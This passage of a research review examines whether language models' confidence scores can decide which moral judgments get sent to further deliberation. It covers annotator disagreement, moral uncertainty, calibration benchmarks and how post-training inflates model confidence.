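Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the human vote on each case. Their strictest measure is the total variation distance, which for two verdicts is the gap between the model's probability for A and the share of people who choose A. The distance is zero in the 60/40 example, and would be 0.4 if the model were certain of A.

A model that gives every case the same score can have an ECE of zero, but its scores are useless for sorting cases. The problem shows up when the model is compared with the human vote on each case. Suppose 90% of people choose A in 50 cases and 30% choose it in the other 50. A model that always gives A a probability of 0.6 has an ECE of zero against a random annotator, because the shares average 60%, but it is 0.3 away from the human vote on every case. In the ChaosNLI test, the correction that cut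 RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 lowered this distance only from 0.26 to 0.22, and the model closely matched the human vote on fewer items than before.

Measuring how divided people are about a particular case requires many annotators, although Tao and colleagues showed that one annotation per case is enough to fit a correction. If 60% of people would give a particular answer, an estimate of that share from three annotators has a standard error of 28 percentage points, and an estimate from 100 still has a standard error of five. Baan and colleagues add that researchers must somehow distinguish real disagreement from careless answers.

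A more basic objection is that the share of people who choose a verdict is not the probability that it is correct. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, criticise Baan and colleagues for treating the two as the same. About 10% of American adults in one survey said that the Earth is flat, but a model with access to the evidence should give that view a probability well below 10%. The share can also understate the probability. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators choose A and 40 choose B, that each is right 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the votes favour A by odds of 1.5 to the power of 20, or more than 3,000 to one. If the annotators all tend to make the same mistakes, however, 100 votes provide little more evidence than one.

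Researchers can check whether vote shares are calibrated when the right answers are known. According to *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), among questions on which the leading option has 60% of the votes, that option should be correct 60% of the time. Contested moral cases have no answer key, so researchers can't use this test on them.

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) accept in a follow-up, *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, that one number cannot represent both human disagreement and the model's chance of error. An even split in the model's probabilities could mean that people are divided or that the prediction is unreliable. They would use the probabilities to represent human variation and estimate the model's errors separately. The output could then be an estimate that about 60% of people would choose A, with 95% confidence in that estimate. They also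 warn that a single human distribution can hide differences between subgroups. If 95% of one community and 25% of another equally large one choose A, the overall share is 60%, which describes neither community.

Turning votes into a probability of correctness requires assumptions about the voters. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, did this for moral values, asking whether a text expresses care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. They used more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people, covering over 100,000 texts from Twitter, Reddit and the news. Their Bayesian method assumes that each text has one true label, which nobody observes, and it estimates the labels and each annotator's error rates together:

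P(true label is k) ∝ π_k × Π θ_j(k, y_j)

Here π_k is the frequency of label k, y_j is the label that annotator j gave, and θ_j(k, y_j) is the probability that this annotator gives that label when k is true. Suppose that half of all texts express care. Two annotators each detect it in half of the texts that express it and wrongly report it in 20% of the others. A third annotator detects it 95% of the time and wrongly reports it 5% of the time. If the first two report care in a text and the third does not, the probability that the text expresses care is about 25%, so the majority label has about a 75% chance of being wrong.

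Skorski and Landowska then treated each language model as an extra annotator. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to texts with and without a given value. On average, the models missed the value in 19.4% of the texts that contained it, compared with 52.7% for people. They wrongly reported it in 16.1% of the texts that didn't contain it, compared with 10.1% for people.

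This is a careful way to extract a single label from a divided panel, but it assumes that one label is true and treats disagreement as error. It would therefore treat a minority with a consistent but different idea of fairness as unreliable annotators. The human miss rate of over 50% is measured against labels that the method inferred. Recognising that a text appeals to loyalty is also a different skill from judging whether loyalty should prevail, so we can't infer from the result how well models judge contested cases.

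### The verdict after reflection

The remaining standard counts a verdict as right if it would survive full information, careful argument and comparison with similar cases. This comes closest to the purpose of an escalation gate, since deliberation is meant to reach a better verdict than the quick one. It also allows the majority to be wrong, and it does not require moral facts that exist independently of anyone's attitudes. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss the philosopher James Lenman's proposal that wondering whether an act is wrong means wondering whether an improved version of oneself, for instance one who is fully informed and clever, would disapprove of it.

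Nobody can look up what an improved judge would say. An operator could ask a panel to study a sample of cases at length, hear the objections and record its final verdicts. This would be slow and expensive, and the verdicts would depend on who sat on the panel. Utilitarians would imagine an improved judge who approves only of what maximises wellbeing, and Kantians one who approves only of acts based on principles that everyone could follow. MacAskill and colleagues add that however we describe the improved judge, we can still doubt whether what they approve of is right.

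One shortcut is to treat the model's answer after deliberation as the correct one. Calibration then measures how well the model's confidence in its fast answer predicts whether deliberation will change it. An operator could use this to avoid deliberation that changes nothing. But a model that makes the same moral mistake before and after deliberation would count as right both times.

Certainty is also different from stability. MacAskill and colleagues describe a person who holds strong moral opinions but changes them with every newspaper they read. This person is very certain at each moment, but it would take little to change their mind. A confidence signal that captured only certainty would not trigger deliberation about any of these opinions.

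### Which kinds of uncertainty can reasoning reduce?

When the dying patient's family asks the doctor what is wrong, a model may be unsure whether to tell them because it doesn't know what the patient would want, or because people disagree about such cases. It may also know her wishes but not how much weight they should have against her family's needs. MacAskill and colleagues use "moral uncertainty" only for this last kind of doubt, which remains when all the relevant facts are known. Their example is Alice, who knows exactly what £20 would do for children at risk of malaria but not how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

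Reasoning can sometimes identify the right act even when it can't settle a relevant fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, A has an expected value of 90, and B and C each have an expected value of zero. The doctor should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better. A model could likewise be evenly split about the facts but almost certain what to do, so a gate should measure the model's uncertainty about the act.

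When people are split 60/40 on a case, a model's deliberation doesn't change the split. It may reveal that part of the split comes from different readings of the case, for instance if some annotators assumed that the patient had agreed to tell her family. Beyond that, its most useful result may be a fair account of the dispute. Wagner and Abend prefer an answer that reports how opinion is divided to one that voices a single side at random, because random selection would give each user one view stated with full confidence. A model may be able to report the division quickly, in which case it doesn't always need to deliberate about a contested case.

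Argument helps most when the uncertainty is about moral theory. MacAskill and colleagues count arguments, intuitions and experiences as "moral information" if they ought to change how strongly someone believes a fundamental moral claim. But more reasoning can rightly leave a model less sure, for example if it encounters a good objection. A gate that passes deliberation only if it ends in high confidence would treat this as a failure.

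Their method for valuing moral information also shows why confidence alone is a poor trigger for deliberation. They imagine a foundation leader who can give $10 million either to malaria prevention or to a campaign for cage-free hens. The malaria grant would provide 100,000 years of healthy life. The leader is 99% certain that better conditions for hens have no moral value, but gives a 1% chance to a view on which the campaign would be worth 3.8 million such years. The campaign's expected value is therefore 38,000 years, so the malaria grant wins. Learning which view is true has only a 1% chance of changing the decision, but the change would gain 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the malaria grant's rate of $100 per year.

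The example uses invented credences and assumes that inquiry would settle the question for certain. Moral reasoning rarely does that, so the real value of inquiry would be lower. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would still accept the first answer, because it is held with 99% confidence, and miss all of that value.

### Can a moral verdict be a confident error?

Moral realists hold that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of them. On this view, a confident error is a false verdict that a model gives with high confidence. The only difficulty is finding such errors without an answer key. If a large majority of people disagree with the model, that is evidence of an error but not proof.

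Good calibration is harder to define for people who deny that there is a single right answer. A relativist, who thinks that verdicts are right or wrong only relative to a moral outlook, can say that a model errs when it misjudges what an outlook implies. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgments express something like a desire, which makes it less clear what 95% confidence could mean. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the strength of a desire would have to represent both how certain someone is and how much the matter counts, even though the two can vary independently. For example, someone may doubt that autonomy has great value but be sure that pleasure has moderate value.

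Lenman's improved self gives non-cognitivists one way to account for moral uncertainty, because a person can be more or less certain what that self would approve of. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this is uncertainty about a matter of fact, which leaves out doubt about the moral standard itself. They conclude that non-cognitivists will find it surprisingly hard, though perhaps not impossible, to account for moral uncertainty, but note that leading non-cognitivists want to do so. So realists are not the only ones who use the idea of being too sure of a moral verdict, even if the other accounts of it are incomplete.

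Some confident errors are errors on any of these views. A model might recommend telling the patient's family because it misread the case and thought that she had agreed. It might give opposite verdicts on two cases that differ only in the names, or overlook a promise that it would treat as decisive if someone pointed it out. An operator can test for these errors without settling what morality is. The views differ when two informed people have considered everything and still disagree. A realist will usually say that one of them is mistaken, while a relativist may say that neither is. But whether or not A is right, a model that is 99% sure that everyone would choose A is wrong about what people would choose.

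### The same verdict for different reasons

Each standard compares verdicts, so a model can meet any of them while relying on reasons that people would reject. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 items from ETHICS, a collection of short moral test questions, and to give their reasons. Three people judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of items.

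The reasons matched less well. For everyday wrongs, annotators could choose from ten moral principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. The average overlap between a person's choices and a model's was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical choices. But the overlap between two people was only 0.42, so 0.35 is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems. The three leading models overlapped much more with one another, at 0.69.

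The clearer evidence is that the models' answers differ from people's in a consistent direction. When judging an excuse for not doing a duty, people most often classified the excuse as irrelevant to the duty (37.9% of their choices), while the leading models most often classified it as morally wrong (57.0%). In one item, someone asks whether the driver is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All the people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong.

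The annotators came from a pool of five with a broadly Central European background, so a different group might have given different reasons. A model's stated reason also may not be what produced its verdict. But if it is, a different reason can lead to a different verdict when the case changes. If the driver had said, "No, because I borrowed this car," the excuse would be just as irrelevant to the toll, but a model that had objected only to the theft might accept it. A confidence of 0.99 in the original verdict would be well calibrated against the human labels, but it would not show whether the model would make this mistake.

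## Do language models know when they are likely to be wrong?

Most research on this question uses trivia, mathematics, science and exam questions, because an answer key shows which answers are wrong. The results show how well confidence signals detect errors when nobody disputes what counts as an error, but they are not direct evidence about moral judgment. Undisputed errors are the easiest case for an escalation gate, so a signal that detects them poorly is a poor candidate for moral cases.

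### The 2022 experiments

Much of the later work builds on experiments by Kadavath and colleagues, who tested four language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), mostly before any post-training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and calibration generally improved with size. On open questions, they used P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is true. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers as a whole. This difference grew with model size, which suggests that as models grow, they improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

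The researchers set a harder test for P(IK), the score that a model learns to give a question before answering it. They trained one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Neither training set included mathematical word problems. The table gives each version's AUROC for the largest model.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds of question |
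|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |

The score learned from trivia worked well on arithmetic, but it was not much better than guessing on word problems and story completion. It was low for almost every story, so a gate with a threshold chosen on trivia would have sent nearly all of them to deliberation. Training on stories raised the AUROC to 0.853. The model could therefore learn to predict its errors on stories, but only from labelled examples of the same task. For ethics, those examples would be labelled moral verdicts.

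P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained relevant information. When the largest model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its score was 18%. Adding an encyclopedia article about the Idaho hall to the prompt raised the score to 78%. Hints for the word problems also raised P(IK), though hints that led to a wrong answer raised it less than hints that led to the right one. A plausible but bad argument in a moral prompt might raise confidence in the same way.

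Kadavath and colleagues caution that their experiments cannot separate what is true from what people say, because their models learned by imitating human writing. This limitation matters more for ethics than for trivia.

### Self-knowledge or a shared sense of difficulty?

A confidence score can predict a model's errors because it may reflect gaps in what that model has learned, or because it may reflect which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different collections of text, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model was more confident on the questions it got right, but only by five to seven percentage points. A's average P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only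 B got right. B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question in six collections covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They then compared the models in pairs to see whether differences in these answers matched differences in performance. For example, if Claude said it could answer a question and Gemini said it couldn't, they checked whether Claude did better.

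Overall, differences in confidence between models were barely correlated with differences in their performance, and the correlation vanished once the researchers accounted for some models being right more often than others. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which items were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes when asked whether they could answer. Confidence appeared to track performance in mathematics only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could solve it.

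One limit of the method is that a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a model that is 60% sure from one that is 99% sure. The models also made their forecasts before attempting the question, whereas an escalation gate scores a fast answer that already exists. The result therefore counts most against a system that uses a model's forecast to skip the fast answer.

A gate also doesn't need the kind of self-knowledge that Moran and Whiting looked for, because a general sense of difficulty is enough to escalate a question that is hard for every model and that this one gets wrong. More worryingly, they found that the link between confidence and performance collapsed when they removed the items on which all the models agreed. Confidence mostly identified questions that were trivial or hopeless for every model. Deliberation is unnecessary for the trivial questions and may not help with the hopeless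 ones. A gate most needs a good score for the questions in between, where deliberation could plausibly turn a wrong answer into a right one.

The text that the models wrote while judging their own ability contained some information that their yes-or-no answers left out. On three of the six collections, a simple classifier that used only surface features of this text predicted success better than those answers did. So even when a model's stated judgment predicts success poorly, its output may contain a better signal.

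### How accurate are stated probabilities?

A percentage carries more information than a yes or no. The Brier score measures how good the percentages are:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the stated probability that answer i is right, and y_i is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, a wrong answer at 60% adds 0.36, and a wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81. A model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to each answer. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also penalises a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones, so a model that always reports its overall accuracy of 80% has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.16.

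ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used this score to test 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions involved spatial reasoning, a quarter precise calculation and a quarter the recall of particular words from well-known books. The rest had answers that a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guessed among the four options and always reported 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

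Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

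The comparison with the volunteer makes the models look better at judging their own answers than they are, because the Brier score also rewards being right more often. The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly. Reporting 70.5% confidence every time would have given a score of 0.705 × 0.295, or 0.208, and the volunteer's actual ratings cut this roughly in half. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% correctly. Reporting that figure every time would have given it 0.143, and its actual score was only 28% lower. It beat the volunteer mainly by answering more questions correctly, while the volunteer's confidence ratings better separated right answers from wrong ones. One volunteer is too few to show how people in general would compare, but the result does show that the best models' stated probabilities contain information about their errors.

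A broader test found that models are usually overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Whether they were overconfident varied with the difficulty of the questions, a pattern that psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect. Models were overconfident on difficult logic questions from a law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%, but most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

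Question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test that varies only difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and current age and guesses their age at death. It also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from American life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, models reported 34.2% confidence on average, but the correct probability was 9.6%.

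The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Claude Haiku 3 is the clearest example of poor calibration. As the questions got harder, its overconfidence grew by almost exactly as much as the best achievable score fell, which is what happens when a model reports about the same confidence however hard the question is.

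Overconfidence on hard questions harms a gate only when it pushes the model's reported confidence above the gate's threshold. With a threshold of 80%, a model that reports 85% when it should report 60% has its fast answer accepted. If it reports 34% when it should report 10%, the gate still escalates the case. A threshold chosen on easy questions is especially risky because models tend to be underconfident on them, so answers given at 85% confidence are right more often than they will be on hard questions.

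### Does confidence change what a model does?

A confidence score that researchers extract from a model might not affect the model's behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-phase experiment to test whether confidence affects a model's choice to answer or abstain.

In phase 1, models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and could not abstain. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. They also asked each model to state its confidence.

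Phase 2 gave the models the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o, the main subject, abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence in phase 1 predicted when it would abstain. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant information.

In Phase 3, the researchers intervened on Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose activations they could change while it ran. From questions the model had answered correctly, they chose 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They subtracted the weak group's average activations from the strong group's to get a direction that represented high confidence. They then pushed the model's activations along this direction, or the opposite way, while it worked on 500 new questions. Without any intervention,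 the model abstained on about 28% of questions. At the strongest settings, abstention fell to 7.0% when the researchers raised confidence and rose to 66.5% when they lowered it.

In phase 4, the models had instructions to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and their phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions they would answer. But they did not apply the rule exactly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. For DeepSeek's model, the corresponding threshold was about 76%, close to the ideal of 80%.

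The intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it has a confound. The researchers chose the two groups of questions partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining, so a direction built from that contrast would likely change abstention whether or not it represents confidence in the answer. Their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but that measure also includes the probability of abstaining. Together, the four phases make a good case that models use something like confidence when they decide whether to answer, but they don't isolate it from a general readiness to answer.

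The experiments also show that a signal can control behaviour without being good at detecting errors. With the option to abstain, GPT-4o gave 229 fewer wrong answers than in phase 1, but also 337 fewer right ones. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have removed about 205 wrong answers and 361 right ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

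Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models can also fail to act on their confidence. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining earned nothing. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 99% when an error costs 100 points. The researchers told ten models the penalty, which they raised to as much as 100 points. The models hardly changed how often they answered, even on very hard expert questions that they usually got wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

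In phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues gave them a penalty and left them to work out the threshold, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The wording of the prompt also matters. Under the first phase 4 prompt, Gemma 3 abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

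An escalation gate avoids this problem because the system, not the model, compares the score with the threshold. Wang and colleagues tested such a rule by applying the ideal threshold to each model's stated confidence. On the expert questions, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, after rescaling for the size of the penalty. All ten models' scores improved but stayed below zero, the score for never answering. The rule corrected poor decisions but could not correct stated confidence that was too high.

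### Readiness to stand by an answer

A model's stated confidence may partly reflect something other than correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and state their confidence, then later showed them their answer again and had them either commit to it or withdraw it. The study could therefore compare how well stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right with how well it predicted whether the model would commit to it.

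Across eight models, stated confidence predicted commitment better than correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probability predicted both about equally well on average. Stated confidence showed the same pattern in reasoning models as in models that answered directly.

A gap of this kind could arise even if stated confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness. If a model withdrew every answer to which it gave less than 70% confidence, for example, its stated confidence would predict withdrawal perfectly. Kumaran tested this explanation in the models that answered directly by removing from stated confidence everything it shared with token probability, the better predictor of correctness. If stated confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness, the remainder should have been noise. Instead, it still predicted commitment, with a median AUROC of 0.64, although it predicted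 correctness no better than guessing, with a median AUROC of 0.49.

The test assumes that token probability captures most of the evidence about correctness. This assumption is reasonable for models that answer directly, but less so for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long chain of thought. Evidence from the activations of one model, Gemma 4 31B, supports the same conclusion. Kumaran trained probes on activations from just after the model had answered and before any mention of withdrawing the answer. The probes predicted whether the model would later withdraw its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66.

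This failure is a problem for a gate because wrong answers that the model would stand by get high confidence scores, so the gate accepts them. The gate would therefore be more likely to miss these mistakes than ones the model is ready to withdraw, which get low scores and go to deliberation.

### Why a threshold can fail under another prompt

A different weakness of token probability is that it depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this effect in five open models on four sets of questions. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct, then computed the token probability of that same answer after different texts.

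The average token probability of an answer was 0.149 when it followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, although the questions, answers and number of errors were the same. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore escalate the average answer in the first setting and accept it in the second. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, token probability was lower than accuracy in 18 after the bare question and higher than accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt.

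The ranking also changed, so moving the threshold would not be enough. AUROC was higher after the original prompt than after the bare question in every combination, averaging 0.757 versus 0.568.

The wording of the instruction explains most of the change. An instruction that asked only for a short guess, with no mention of confidence, already brought the average AUROC to about 0.72. The bare question probably leaves the model free to begin with a full sentence, so even a correct one-word answer gets little probability. The operator should compute the score under the prompt that produced the fast answer, and test the threshold again whenever the prompt changes. Retesting is hard in a conversation, where every turn changes the text before the next answer.

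Stated confidence shows such effects too. When Kim and Kang inserted an answer and asked the model only for a probability, the probability for a correct answer changed depending on how they wrote it. The probabilities also barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

### Which signals rank errors best?

The table directly compares token probability and stated confidence in these studies, using their AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. The first two rows show ranges, and the last two show averages.

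| Study | Models and questions | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Four models answering directly; factual questions | 0.63–0.75 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Kumaran | Four models answering directly; factual and exam questions | 0.62–0.80 | 0.51–0.68 |
| Kim and Kang, original prompt | Five open models; four sets of questions | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Kim and Kang, bare question | The same models, questions and answers | 0.57 | 0.70 |

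For models that answer directly, token probability is a better signal than stated confidence, provided that the system computes it under the prompt that produced the answer. If the system uses a different prompt, stated confidence does better. For reasoning models, neither signal is clearly better. Kumaran could compare them in seven combinations of reasoning model and question set, and stated confidence ranked errors better in four. None of these comparisons includes agreement among repeated answers or semantic entropy, which may do better than either signal.

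Probing the models' activations did not improve the ranking much. In Gemma 3, a probe on the activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token probability. The Gemma 4 probe had an AUROC of about 0.66, roughly the same as stated confidence and token probability combined.

The difference between an AUROC of 0.60 and one of 0.75 is large in practice. In the worked example of 1,000 moral cases, a two-level score with an AUROC of 0.75 sent 120 of the 200 errors to deliberation. At 0.60, it would send only 72, and the number of right answers after deliberation would fall from 868 to about 837.

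The model and the task can matter as much as the choice of signal. In one study, the AUROC for token probability ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 with the same method throughout. The AUROC for P(IK) ranged from 0.61 to 0.93 when the same trained model faced different kinds of question. Newer models aren't reliably better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a worse Brier score than the older Gemini 2.5 models. An AUROC measured on one model's trivia answers is therefore weak evidence about another model, or about the same model on a different kind of question.

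## Does post-training make confidence less reliable?

Kadavath and colleagues got their encouraging results mostly from models that had not gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but most people use models that have. There is good evidence that post-training makes confidence less calibrated. It is less clear whether it also makes confidence less useful for ranking right answers above wrong ones, which matters more for an escalation gate.

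The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. Confidence matched accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards.

Comparing the same model before and after post-training is important because calibration varies so much between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers that GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

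Developers rarely publish such comparisons now. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed the public reports on nine later releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Outside researchers therefore work mostly with open models.

### Why rewards push confidence up

Suppose a model is asked many questions that it cannot tell apart. Answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the rest. Let p be the probability that the model gives to A. Pretraining minimises log loss, which is the negative log of the probability given to the right answer. As in the example of annotators who split 60 to 40, the average loss is lowest at p = 0.6, so pretraining favours the calibrated value.

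Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument from single words to whole answers. If a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by giving less probability to every wording of its favoured answer. They argue that pretraining makes such easy improvements, provided the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing.

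They tested this by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and using the share of the largest group as the confidence. Across four datasets and models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, only base models (those without post-training) that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Instruction-tuned models and base models that wrote a chain of thought first were not. The theory also predicts the chain-of-thought result, because a model that has to work out an answer can't predict that answer beforehand. An operator should therefore test confidence after deliberation separately from confidence in an answer given without it.

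Reinforcement learning has a different objective. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is

R(p) = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The average reward increases with p up to p = 1. A model that always answers A gets an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.52 for one that answers A 60% of the time.

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose that the original model gave A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and that the penalty has a weight of 0.1. The objective becomes

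J(p) = 0.4 + 0.2p − 0.1 × [p ln(p/0.6) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.4)]

At the maximum the slope is zero, so

0.2 = 0.1 × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(0.6/0.4)]

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2 + ln 1.5

p/(1 − p) = 1.5 × e² ≈ 11.1

p ≈ 0.92

A is still right 60% of the time, but the model now gives it a probability of 0.92. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would have escalated these questions before training but would accept the fast answers afterward. The table repeats the calculation for other questions on which the original model was calibrated.

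| How often A is right, and its original probability | Probability of A after training |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | Above 0.999 |

The order of the questions by confidence has not changed, so in this idealised case training ruins the calibration but leaves the AUROC as it was. An operator with labelled cases could restore the gate by raising the threshold. Training does more damage to signals based on repeated sampling. If the probability of A is 0.6, ten sampled answers would all be A only 0.6% of the time. At 0.92, this would happen about 42% of the time.

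Actual training may not preserve the order. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, show that without a penalty or other pressure towards variety, one optimal policy gives all the probability to a single correct response. They argue that this near-certainty then spreads to similar questions outside the training data, for which that response may be wrong.

### The same models before and after

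The clearest evidence on calibration comes from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), which compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on four-option exam questions. It measures expected calibration error (ECE) over the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. With the same plain prompt, ECE averaged 0.062 for the base versions and 0.193 for the instruction-tuned versions. Adding the chat format normally used with these models raised the instruction-tuned average to 0.220.

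The models became less calibrated while their accuracy rose by about five percentage points over the same steps. The effect varied widely, with ECE rising from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show which stage worsened calibration.

In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) isolated one stage of post-training. They gave two small models a further round of reinforcement learning with a standard reward model, which scores answers by predicted human preference. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all four comparisons on arithmetic problems. In one, it rose from 0.43 to 0.51, but accuracy fell by almost seven points, which could explain most of the increase. In another, ECE rose from 0.074 to 0.127 although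 accuracy hardly changed.

Ma and colleagues studied rewards for answers that a program can check. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On one competition test, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98 during training. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. "Overconfidence" is the calibration gap counted only where confidence exceeds accuracy.

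| Signal | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.776 |
| Token probability | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

(The paper prints 0.796 for the first AUROC, but the results on its five tests average 0.776.)

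ECE improved for both signals because accuracy rose by 11 points, closer to the model's high confidence. Overconfidence worsened for token probability but improved for stated confidence, so whether this training makes models more overconfident depends on the signal. Both signals got worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, and stated confidence ended up barely better than guessing. This is one model, and at least two of the tests have only 30 problems each, but it is direct evidence that training can worsen the ranking, which moving a threshold cannot fix.

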